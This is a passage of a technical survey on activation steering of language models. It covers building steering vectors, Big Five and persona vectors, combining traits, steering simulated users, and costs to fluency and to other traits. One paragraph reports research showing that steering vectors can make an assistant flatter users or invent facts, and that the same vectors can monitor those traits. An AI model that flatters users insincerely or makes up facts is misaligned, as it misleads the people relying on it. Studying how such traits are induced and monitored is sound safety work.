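The coefficient varies by only about a fifth, so it may mainly give every trait more than twice its nominal strength relative to the base model. The researchers prove that their rule expresses a trait more strongly than a plain product with the same sᵢ, but a plain product with a larger sᵢ might do equally well.

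To test overlap, Yang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B continue film reviews, a task with no assistant or simulated user. They used one prompt for inoffensive text with a slightly negative feeling and another for a very positive tone. The average positive-sentiment score was 0.533 with a plain product and 0.556 with their rule. In the reverse test, with a very negative tone and a slightly positive distraction, the gain was 1.3 points. Both gains are small, and the researchers wrote the conflict into the prompts.

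Perplexity fell much further, from 15.5 to 6.6 in the positive test. The text may have become more fluent, but bland or repetitive text also has low perplexity, and the researchers report no human ratings that would show which explanation is right.

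## How does changing a model's internal activations set a trait?

Classifiers and mixtures of adapters change a trait by altering the next-token probabilities. Activation steering acts earlier, by adding a steering vector to the model's activations as it generates text. This requires one extra addition per token instead of a second model run, but the developer needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

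### Activations and layers

The activations for each token form a list of numbers (3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, for example). The list passes through layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes a result from the current token's list and those of earlier tokens, then adds that result to the current token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into logits.

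Every layer adds to the same running total, so a program can add a steering vector between two layers, and the later layers will process it along with everything else. A useful steering vector has to match a pattern that the model already produces when it writes with the trait, because adding random numbers would only disturb the text.

### Building a steering vector

The basic recipe has five steps:

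1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the trait but share a topic, such as a talkative and a terse answer to the same question.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations at every layer.
3. At each layer, subtract the average for the terse answers from the average for the talkative ones. The topics largely cancel because each one appears on both sides.
4. Try the resulting vectors on practice prompts and choose the layer that works best.
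5. Multiply the vector by a control strength and add it to the activations at every token the model writes.

In symbols, the vector is

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it),

and the steered activations are

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where h is the list of activations, ‖h‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and α is the control strength. With α = 0.2, the added push is a fifth as long as the activations themselves. Some researchers leave out the factor ‖h‖ or measure it differently, so strengths from different papers aren't comparable.

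Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and a developer recorded these averages:

| Question | Talkative answer | Terse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling an egg | (4, 7) | (2, 2) | (2, 5) |
| Putting up a shelf | (5, 1) | (1, −2) | (4, 3) |

The average difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so v/‖v‖ is (0.6, 0.8). A new question produces the activations (8, −6), which have a length of 10. A strength of 0.2 adds 0.2 × 10 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (9.2, −4.4). The activations' position along the vector is the sum of the products of matching entries, so steering moves it from 8 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.8 = 0 to 9.2 × 0.6 − 4.4 × 0.8 = 2.

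### Why doubling the strength need not double the trait

A strength of 0.4 moves the position to 4, exactly twice as far. What happens to the trait depends on what the later layers do with that position. Suppose it sets the log-odds that the model writes another sentence instead of stopping:

| Strength | Position | Chance of another sentence | Average sentences per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
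| 0.2 | 2 | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.98 | 56 |

Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 barely changes the chance of another sentence but makes replies nearly seven times as long.

Most models also rescale the activations to a standard size at the start of each layer, so a very strong push mainly shrinks everything else in them. In the example, doubling the strength from 1 to 2 raises the trait's part of the rescaled activations by only 26 percent, while the part from the user's question shrinks from 71 to 45 percent of its original size.

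A trait can also be near its ceiling before any steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes tests of 53 traits in two open models. In one model, raising the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 increased the score for hyperbole by 42 points and for impoliteness by 41, while the score for respectfulness fell by 1.6. An assistant already trained to be respectful has little room to become more so.

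### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the method. A developer supplies a trait's name and description, and a program writes prompts that make an assistant show the trait or its opposite. The paper tests this on two open assistants with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It focuses on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), and also tests politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

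Adding the sycophancy vector made the assistant flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts. This is evidence that the vectors help cause the traits rather than merely accompany them. The position of the model's activations along a vector also predicted the assistant's behavior before it had written anything, so a developer can use the same vector to monitor a trait. The three main traits concern what an assistant says at least as much as how it says it, so these results are only indirect evidence about verbosity or repetition.

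### The Big Five in a 70-billion-parameter model

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for each trait. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on each trait. The model then answered ten ordinary questions while following each character's self-description. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the score.

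The vectors were good at detecting traits. They cleanly separated adjectives associated with high trait scores from those associated with low scores, even though the researchers had not used these adjectives to build the vectors.

Steering worked in a narrow test. The model had to choose the five statements that best described it from a list of ten, five extraverted (such as "I make friends easily") and five introverted (such as "I have little to say"). As the steering strength rose, its choices moved from introverted to extraverted in unevenly spaced steps. Beyond a strength of 0.4 in either direction, it wrote gibberish.

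Steering had little or no observable effect in two other settings. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model chose statements to match that character at every steering strength. In open-ended answers, such as describing a difficult decision or talking to a dissatisfied customer, the researchers saw little change. They judged this by reading the answers, without a numerical measure, so they may have missed small effects.

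Frising and Balcells suggest that the context may have overridden the vector or that one direction may be too simple to represent a whole personality trait. Another possible reason is that they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas the usual method adds it at every token of the reply. Adding it once may be enough to change a choice from a list, but the effect may fade over several paragraphs.

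The regression may also be part of the problem. Each trait has ten items with five possible answers, which allows at most 41 different scores, and the researchers averaged the activations of all characters who shared a score. The regression therefore had at most 41 points from which to find each direction, while each list of activations has thousands of entries. Many directions would predict the scores equally well, and the one the regression picks may not affect what the model writes. *The Steerable Self* compares methods on small Llama models and reports a similar weakness. Activation addition raised Big Five scores by about 25 percent at the best layer, but vectors from probes (simple classifiers or regressions that predict a trait from activations) were unreliable.

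### Giving users the slider

Probe vectors can work in open-ended replies, however. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) used them in *Steerable Chatbots* to let people adjust an assistant's recommendations, for example from budget to luxury. These preferences concern content rather than manner, but the control works the same way. The researchers tested five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters on 30 real requests, such as where to eat in San Francisco. They scored each reply by how much more it resembled Yelp reviews of expensive places than reviews of cheap ones. Within a limited range of steering strengths, the effect, adjusted for text quality, grew almost linearly with strength. Outside that range, text quality fell.

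Fourteen people then rated their preferences from 1 to 10 before using a 9-billion-parameter assistant to plan gifts, trips, restaurant visits and meals. Each person tried three steered versions of the assistant and one that responded only to prompts.

| Version | How the strength is set | Correlation between strength and replies | Correlation between replies and the user's own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
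| Select | The user moves a slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibrate | The user first chooses between sample replies | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learn | The program infers it from the user's messages | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prompt only | No steering | – | 0.11 |

The slider has the clearest result because its replies followed both the setting and the user's preference. Calibrate matched users' preferences best, but steering explains little of that match because its strength was unrelated to the replies. One participant, who ended calibration at 75 percent budget, was unhappy with the suggestions and corrected the steering through prompts, repeatedly asking for designer gifts until the assistant offered them.

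The p-values also overstate the certainty of the correlations. With 14 independent observations, a correlation of 0.46 would arise by chance about one time in ten, yet the paper gives a p-value below 0.001. The researchers must have counted individual replies as independent observations, though many came from the same person.

Participants did not rate any steered version significantly higher than the prompt-only one for satisfaction, control or willingness to use it again, but they expected the steered versions to remember their preferences better. All 14 participants chose a steered version as their favourite, with six choosing Select, five Learn and three Calibrate. If people liked all four versions equally, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of everyone choosing a steered one. Interviews suggest that the favourites differed because some people wanted to choose the assistant's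 settings themselves, while others preferred to talk and let it adjust.

### Conversational moves and reply length

*LATENT-IM* (Avsian, Dokme and colleagues, 2026) steered the kind of move a speaker makes next, which is closer to manner. Its models process speech and text, and play the follower in two-person tasks, such as drawing a route that a partner describes. The follower acts on instructions, so the role is closer to an assistant's than a user's.

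For each of five moves, the researchers compared the model's activations at the start of human replies that made the move with those at the start of other replies. They gave less weight to entries that varied widely among replies of the same kind. They then added each vector in turn to the same set of unseen conversations and had a classifier name the resulting move. In the full table of results, each row is a vector and each column a resulting move, so the diagonal holds the intended moves and the other cells the unintended ones. These are the intended moves for Qwen2.5-Omni:

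| Vector | What the move does | Share of replies that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks for new information | 0.96 |
| Check | Confirms what the partner said | 0.70 |
| Explain | Volunteers information | 0.70 |
| Acknowledge | Shows that the follower has heard | 0.65 |
| Reply | Answers a question | about 0.29 |

(The last figure follows from the average of 0.66 across all five. Another passage of the paper puts it at 0.14.)

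Without steering, only 5% of the model's responses were queries and 7% were explanations, so both vectors had large effects. But on average, a third of the steered responses made an unintended move. The reply vector did worst, partly because its output resembled acknowledgements. For example, "yeah" can answer a question or just show attention.

A follower who asks a question 96 percent of the time would be exhausting to work with, so Avsian and colleagues trained a small controller that uses the model's activations to choose a move before each turn. It matched the human follower's choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for always picking the most common move. A perfect match is impossible because people respond differently to the same words. For example, after "do you see what I mean", one follower said "yeah" and another asked a question.

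The researchers also varied the strength while telling the system which move to make. Accuracy rose from 33 percent with no steering to 53 percent at a strength of 0.5 and 64 percent at 1, then fell to 55 percent at 2. The layer mattered even more. Steering an early layer gave 25 percent accuracy, worse than no steering, while middle and late layers gave 48 and 47 percent. Choosing a separate layer for each move gave 65 percent.

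Across three models and three datasets, steered models made the requested move 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 35.1 percent for FUDGE, a form of classifier-guided decoding, and 34.4 percent for unsteered models. The gap probably overstates steering's advantage over FUDGE, because the researchers tuned the steering layer and strength for each move but fixed FUDGE's strength at 1. They also tuned the steering vectors with the same classifier that later scored them. The classifier agreed with the majority of three human judges on 74 percent of generated responses, and ranking the methods by the human labels gave nearly the same order.

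A separate vector controlled length. To compute it, the researchers took the average activations of turns after which the partner spoke and subtracted those of turns after which the same person kept talking. Responses averaged 71.3 words at a strength of −1, 24.9 without steering and 10.4 at a strength of 1, so length changed by a similar factor in each direction (2.9 and 2.4). Unlike the end-of-text bias described earlier, which changes the score of a single token, this vector can also change the words that lead up to the ending. The researchers report that the text stayed fluent across the whole range of strengths.

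### Making a simulated user less like an assistant

Naous and colleagues found that assistant models are too cooperative when they simulate users. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this problem in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B. They gave the model 720 real conversations between people and chatbots and had it reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the average activations of the assistant reflections from those of the user reflections to get a user-role vector.

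They compared it with other vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The user-role vector had a negative cosine similarity with the vectors for most of 20 assistant-like traits, especially accommodating, rational and cooperative. The values were modest, so the vector is more than the reverse of cooperativeness.

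In the first test, the model wrote requests for help with a task, without any instruction to act as a user. A judge model scored the requests from 1 to 5. Steering at layer 11 with a strength of 0.3 raised brevity from 1.7 to 3.5 and informality from 1.0 to 3.7. When asked to seek help with flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model listed steps for the assistant to follow. The steered model wrote, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture," and asked for guidance.

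In the second test, on engagement, the model read real eight-turn conversations and predicted after each turn whether the user would leave. With steering at 0.3, it predicted an early departure in 67 percent of conversations, up from 48 percent, but it was no better at predicting when the user would leave. It named the correct turn in only 4.4 percent of them, the same as without steering, and in about 15 percent it predicted that the user would leave after the first turn.

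In the third test, the simulated user played a student learning mathematics. The table shows how often messages from real and simulated students contained each of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Real students | Unsteered | Strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

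Steering brought misunderstandings close to the rate seen in real students, pushed doubts and mistakes far past their real rates, and hardly affected the excess of questions. No single steering strength could correct all four. A judge's rating of overall similarity to real students rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, and the gain came from writing style.

The vector also counteracted individual profiles. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, applying the vector at a strength of 0.3 lowered the similarity rating from 3.49 to 3.20, probably because a vector averaged over hundreds of conversations pushes every simulated user towards the same typical user.

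According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, the vector for a trait changes with the persona the model has adopted. A verbosity vector built from an assistant's replies may therefore work less well when the model is simulating a user.

### Adding several vectors

The simplest way to combine traits is to add their vectors. In two dimensions, suppose the talkative direction is (1, 0) and the warm direction is (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6 between them because the warm replies in the training data also tended to be long. A developer who wants a talkative but cold assistant adds 2 × (1, 0) and subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (0.8, −1.6). Subtracting the warm vector cancels most of the push along the talkative direction, reducing it from 2 to 0.8, an effect called interference.

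Making the vectors orthogonal, meaning perpendicular, preserves the full push along the talkative direction but weakens the push along the original warm one. The Gram-Schmidt procedure subtracts from the warm vector the part that lies along the talkative vector, which leaves (0, 1) after rescaling. The combined push becomes (2, −2), with the full 2 along the talkative direction. But the push along the original warm direction is 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.4 instead of −2. If the original direction was the one that made replies sound warm, the assistant will hardly sound cold.

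Interference also arises because the first vector changes the input to later layers. Developers normally build each vector from unaltered activations, so a second vector added at a later layer acts on activations unlike those it was built from. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, address this with Sequential Adaptive Steering. They train a probe for the first trait in the usual way and use its weights as the steering vector. For the second trait, they train a probe at a later layer on a mixture of unaltered activations and activations altered by the first vector at random strengths. They train the third probe on activations altered by the first two vectors, and so on.

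The random strengths are unrelated to the label that the new probe has to predict, so they add noise. If the first vector mainly shifts the first number in the list, that number becomes noisy and the new probe learns to rely on others. The second vector should then work whether the first slider is up, down or at zero.

Hoppe and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. The model responded to 44 questionnaire statements in its own words, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5.

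| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.2 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.5 |
| Random choice of layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.8 |

Vectors trained separately damaged the text more and moved the traits less. The choice of layer mattered just as much, and choosing layers at random removed almost the whole effect. The researchers chose each layer by the Fisher ratio, which is the squared gap between the average positions of high and low examples along the vector, divided by the sum of the two groups' variances.

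The researchers also produced other profiles from the same vectors by changing only the signs of the strengths. A pessimistic profile raised neuroticism by 0.63 and lowered conscientiousness by 0.77 and openness by 0.90, while extraversion stayed at 3.50. Adding a trait is less convenient than adding an adapter because the developer has to decide the order of the traits in advance and retrain every probe that comes after the new one.

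These scores mostly reflect how the model describes itself. Each response was a sentence of under 15 words about a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and a model can claim to be talkative without writing at length. A separate count of words in open-ended replies gives some evidence that steering also changes how the model writes. Markers of extraversion, which included wordiness and emphatic language, rose by 31 percent between strengths of −2 and 2, but the increase came mainly from emphatic language. The size of the main result is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives a rise of 2.26 for neuroticism, while its table implies 1.22 for the same profile.

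### Are personality vectors independent?

Researchers disagree about how much interference to expect. Frising and Balcells found that their five vectors were nearly orthogonal, and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes approximately orthogonal personality vectors that a developer can add and subtract. But *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports substantial dependence between vectors in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Ministral. At least one pair of the Llama vectors had a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. Hoppe and colleagues also saw clear overlap between separately trained vectors, such as those for extraversion and openness.

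Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers build the vectors. Frising and Balcells fitted graded scores from fictional characters in a 70-billion-parameter model, while Bhandari and colleagues contrasted texts labelled high and low on a trait and averaged the result over layers. If the extraverted texts are also more agreeable, the resulting vector captures both traits. Noise can also make vectors look independent. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 1/64, or about 0.016, so poorly estimated vectors will tend to be nearly orthogonal.

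Papers also measure the independence of trait vectors differently. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports an effective rank of 97 to 99 percent for the Big Five and Myers-Briggs traits in three model families, and 85 percent for an improvised list of traits. Effective rank estimates how many separate directions a set of vectors covers, as a share of the maximum. It can stay high even when vectors overlap. By the usual definition, two vectors with a cosine of 0.3 still score 99 percent, and two with a cosine of 0.5 score 96 percent. Papers that use different measures could therefore disagree about whether the same vectors are nearly orthogonal or substantially dependent.

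Bhandari and colleagues also measured behaviour by steering each trait up and down, having GPT-4o-mini score the model's interview answers from 1 to 5, and subtracting the low score from the high one. They then repeated the test with vectors made exactly orthogonal. For Llama 3, the target trait and the most affected other trait changed as follows.

| Steered trait | Target, original vectors | Largest side effect, original | Target, orthogonal vectors | Largest side effect, orthogonal |
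|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original vectors, the largest side effect and the intended effect both averaged 3.1 points. Making the vectors orthogonal reduced the average side effect only to 2.9 points, and the text became less fluent. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also reports that Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization made almost no difference to behaviour. Hoppe and colleagues found that it preserved the quality of their text no better than simply adding the vectors.

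One reason is that the correction is small. Bhandari and colleagues' orthogonal vectors retained 83 to 94 percent of the original signal, so they still had much the same directions and effects.

A deeper reason is that a cosine only compares two vectors, while behaviour depends on how each one affects the later layers. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal, and the later layers make a reply sound warmer whenever the sum of the two numbers rises. Both vectors then add the same amount of warmth. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a similar case, in which vectors for traits such as autonomy, persistence and deference had cosines of at most 0.086, but steering with different vectors led to the same overall change in behaviour.

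The judge may also account for some of the overlap. It can rate a cheerful, enthusiastic answer high on openness, extraversion and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, even if the vector changed only the answer's tone. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that model judges may favour exaggerated answers over subtle ones. Bhandari and colleagues had no human raters to check either possibility.

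The strength of steering probably matters too. Hoppe and colleagues also tested the same Llama model with a questionnaire and a GPT judge, but the traits they did not target stayed close to their starting scores. Their shifts in the targeted traits were mostly around one point from the unsteered score, while those of Bhandari and colleagues spanned about three of the four points on the scale. Pushing an assistant to the extreme of one trait may make it harder to keep the others neutral. Nobody has yet run both methods at matched strengths, which would show how much of the difference comes from Sequential Adaptive Steering itself.

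Another option, which doesn't assume that traits can be separated, is to extract one vector directly from examples of the whole combination. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does this, then checks how much of that vector the single-trait vectors explain. For a simulated user with eight traits at three levels, however, each of the 6,561 profiles would need its own examples, which is the problem that mixing was meant to solve.

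## What does steering cost in fluency, accuracy and other traits?

Steering can damage a reply's language, worsen its content, or change a trait the developer didn't ask to change. Suppose a developer makes an assistant warmer, and a user asks how long to boil an egg. The reply may be garbled. It may be fluent but wrong, for example by agreeing with the user's guess that two minutes will give a firm yolk. Or it may be fluent and correct but three times as long as before. A test for one of these harms can miss the other two. A grammar classifier, for instance, would give the two-minute answer a perfect score.

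### What fluency scores miss

Researchers often check for damaged language with perplexity. If a scoring model gives the T words of a text the probabilities p₁ … p_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ),

and lower values count as more fluent. If each word of "Boil it for seven minutes" has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. Now let the assistant write the sentence twice more. The repeats are easy to predict, so each repeated word might have a probability of 0.95. Perplexity falls to 1.8, although the reply has got worse. An apt but unusual word has the opposite effect, so steering towards specificity can look like damage.

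The distinct-word ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, detects that repetition. One copy of the sentence scores 1 and three copies score 0.33. But the ratio ignores word order, so "minutes seven for it boil" still scores 1. It also falls in any long text, because words such as "the" recur. A grammar classifier should detect the scrambled order, but ECO's nearly constant grammar scores suggested that it would miss a grammatical reply that makes no sense.

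A model judge can assess meaning, but its score depends on how the researcher words the question, and it may miss faults it shares with the model that wrote the text. Human readers are the best test of whether people can understand a text, but they disagree with one another and seldom check facts unless asked.

All these scores are misleading when fluency is itself the steered trait. For a simulated user with fluency set to low, a low score is a success. The developer still has to check that the faults resemble human ones, and a classifier may give the same score to a plausible hesitation ("Um, next, next step") and to noise ("step the um of"). A better test is whether readers can work out what the simulated user wants as often as they can with real hesitant speakers.

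### How far a developer can push

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model steered towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They built a steering vector for each emotion from labelled Reddit comments and added it at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They stopped at 0.35 because stronger steering had often produced incoherent text in early trials.

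The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to compare coffee and tea. Each of the 190 participants read the answers to one prompt for every emotion at every strength. They rated each answer from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility. The table shows the average ratings for three of the target emotions.

| Strength | Anger | Comprehensibility | Disgust | Comprehensibility | Fear | Comprehensibility |
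|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 5.79 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 2.29 | 5.84 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 | 5.58 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 | 5.00 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Perceived anger rose from 0.91 to 3.36 at a steering strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.10 at 0.35. Comprehensibility dropped by 0.9 in the same step, so the text may have become too garbled for readers to recognise the anger. But disgust kept rising while comprehensibility fell to 2.77, perhaps because a few revolting words convey disgust even in a broken sentence. Joy and sadness also peaked at 0.30, and surprise never rose meaningfully.

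Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, where comprehensibility has hardly changed. But at that strength, the three emotions in the table reach only about 30 percent of their largest gain. Most of the effect comes at strengths where the text is already getting harder to read, and some emotions reduce comprehensibility more than others for the same gain. At 0.25, fear has risen by 3.2 points and comprehensibility has fallen by 0.6, while anger has risen by only 2.0 and comprehensibility has fallen by 0.8. A developer would have to choose the strength separately for each emotion.

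These averages are less certain than the number of participants suggests. The model wrote one text per prompt for each emotion and strength, so each average covers just 19 texts. A few unusual texts could explain why anger dips between 0.10 and 0.15. Individual raters also agreed only modestly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was 0.24 to 0.43 for every emotion except surprise, where it was 0.05. Averaging ten raters raised reliability to between 0.71 and 0.87 for the emotions other than surprise.

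The study also supports automatic scoring less strongly than its abstract implies. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of quality, but the researchers calculated that figure from ratings of emotion. For comprehensibility, they show that human and automatic scores start to fall at about the same steering strength. The model that wrote the texts also produced the automatic scores.

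Comprehensibility ratings also don't measure changes in content. Without steering, the model described a typical family day in the 1980s with bacon for breakfast and board games after dinner. With anger at 0.2, it described children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and a mother who has no washing machine. The steered text is still easy to follow. Such changes are harmless in an invented scene, but they would be a serious fault in an answer to a factual question.

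A good steering strength can be just below an unusable one. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) steered assistants to act on communicative intent, which is what someone hopes to achieve with a message. For example, a person who writes that they are proud of a birdhouse they made wants recognition. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave recognition without unrequested feedback in 65 percent of replies. The rate rose to 82 percent at a strength of 0.5 and 98 percent at 1.0. At 1.5, the next strength tested, the text lost coherence. Kwon's coherence check required only a minimum length and a sufficient share of distinct tokens, so replies could have stopped making sense at a lower strength and still passed.

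The 98 percent also depends on short replies, which Kwon limited to 40 tokens. In a separate test on 24 messages, the steered assistant offered feedback in 3 replies when the limit was 45 tokens and in 17 when it was 100. It began by acknowledging the achievement, then went back to giving advice.

Steering also suppressed feedback that people had requested. When the message asked for blunt criticism, two Qwen models offered feedback 77 and 80 percent of the time without steering, but 7 and 12 percent with it. Kwon argues that the vector does more than turn feedback off, since it is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates replies with feedback from those without. But the research on vector interference showed that nearly perpendicular directions can still have overlapping effects on behaviour.

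The success rate also depended on the measure. Kwon counted feedback with a list of phrases, then tried a program that compares the overall meaning of a reply with sample replies. For the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate was 60 percent with the phrase list and 90 percent with the program, because the program counted warm replies that went on to offer tips as successes. Human raters agreed more closely with the phrase list.

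### Changes in other traits

Participants in the emotion study also noticed emotions that the researchers had not steered toward. At a strength of 0.25, the disgust vector made texts seem about as angry (2.97) as the anger vector did (2.95). An automatic emotion classifier detected much less of this mixing, but it divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so it cannot give a text high scores for two at once.

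Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report similar side effects from plain style instructions in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They surveyed 125 papers on conversational agents and chose 13 style words that often appear in prompts, such as "helpful", "friendly", "professional" and "empathetic". Eight models then replied to opening messages from chatbot requests and everyday conversations. For each message and style, a model wrote five replies with an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response". On each of the 13 styles, a judge model compared each of these replies with one that the replying model had written without a style instruction. If the friendly replies win half the comparisons for professionalism, the instruction has left professionalism unchanged.

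Reply length can sway such a judge, so the researchers kept it similar across replies. They had each model answer each message five times without a style instruction or a word limit, averaged the word counts, and asked for about that many words in all later replies. They also left out "concise", "detailed" and "short". These controls make the comparison cleaner, but they prevent it from showing whether a friendly assistant would normally talk more.

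Asking for one style moved the win rates for the other styles by an average of 16.6 percentage points from 50 percent. More than half of the pairs of styles showed a statistically significant shift of at least 10 points. To find the most important side effects, the researchers used a score that counts only changes opposite to what the similarity of the two style words would suggest. For example, the score does not count an increase in caring when friendliness is requested, however large the increase is.

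By this score, asking for friendliness made replies less professional, and this was the largest side effect in everyday conversation for six of the eight models. On Qwen3.5-27B, the friendly reply won only 9 percent of the comparisons for professionalism. For chatbot requests, the largest side effect on four models was that asking for professionalism made replies seem less friendly. This effect was milder, with the professional replies winning 37 to 47 percent of the comparisons for friendliness. Some effects were lopsided. In everyday conversation, asking for helpfulness made replies more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing style made them less helpful.

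One model's friendly replies added reassurance, good wishes and words such as "wonderful" and "lovely". This wording made the replies friendlier but less professional, so taking it out undoes some of the friendliness. That may be why these effects are hard to remove.

Cho and colleagues tried four remedies for the largest side effect for each model and type of message. The first was to ask in the prompt for both the intended style and the affected one (or for the intended style "but not" the other, if the side effect was an increase). The second was to add a steering vector for the affected style. The third was to fine-tune models on replies to the two-style prompt, and the fourth was to train models to prefer those replies to the originals, using direct preference optimization (DPO).

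| Remedy | Change in requested style (points) | Correction of affected style (points) | Cases where the requested style was lost | Cases where the side effect was corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-style prompt | −13.5 | +28.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Steering vector | −21.9 | +19.2 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning | −22.1 | +26.6 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| DPO | −26.9 | +29.8 | 58.3% | 50.0% |

Every remedy weakened the requested style on average. With the two-style prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's win rate rose from 9 to 60 percent for professionalism but fell from 95 to 76 percent for friendliness. The researchers chose the best layer for each steering vector but did not tune its strength, so steering might do better than the table shows. The first row covers all eight models, and the other rows cover only the six with public weights.

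No human raters checked these results. A second judge model agreed with the first on 76 percent of individual comparisons, but the two judges' win rates correlated at 0.98. The overall pattern therefore doesn't depend much on which of these two models is the judge, though people might judge differently.

An unrequested change in a simulated user can spoil the test it was built for. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, studied simulated users who browse recommended films and CDs. Prompts set each user's traits. One trait, activity, is supposed to control only how long the user browses, while others control what the user likes. Each user could see up to 20 recommendations, four to a page, with the most suitable first.

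In one simulator, where half the recommendations suited the user, raising simulated users' activity from low to high increased the average number of film pages viewed from 1.0 to 3.1 and the satisfaction score from 3.18 to 7.44. When only a tenth of the recommendations suited them, highly active users still gave an average score of 6.51, about twice what low-activity users gave when half did. Someone comparing two recommendation systems with different mixes of simulated users could therefore easily pick the worse one.

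Real people do not become less choosy as they become more active. In the film data, more active people gave lower ratings on average, and the CD data showed the same tendency very weakly. To correct this in simulated users, Kim and colleagues tell each one whether a page meets a standard based on the real person's past choices. After two poor pages in a row, the simulated user has to leave, whatever their activity level. This rule addresses the problem directly, but it requires a record of past choices. A developer who steers engagement in a simulated cook could check for the same problem by testing whether highly engaged cooks are also more satisfied with bad answers.

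### Is the trait or the method to blame?

Some losses come from the trait itself, however the developer produces it. Brief replies, for example, leave out facts. Suppose an assistant's usual 100-word answers contain eight useful facts, and a careful editor can fit five of them into 30 words. Brevity then accounts for three missing facts. If the steered 30-word answers contain only four facts, the steering method accounts for one more. Comparing them only with the unsteered answers would attribute all four missing facts to the method. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs to compare the steered replies with equally brief replies produced another way.

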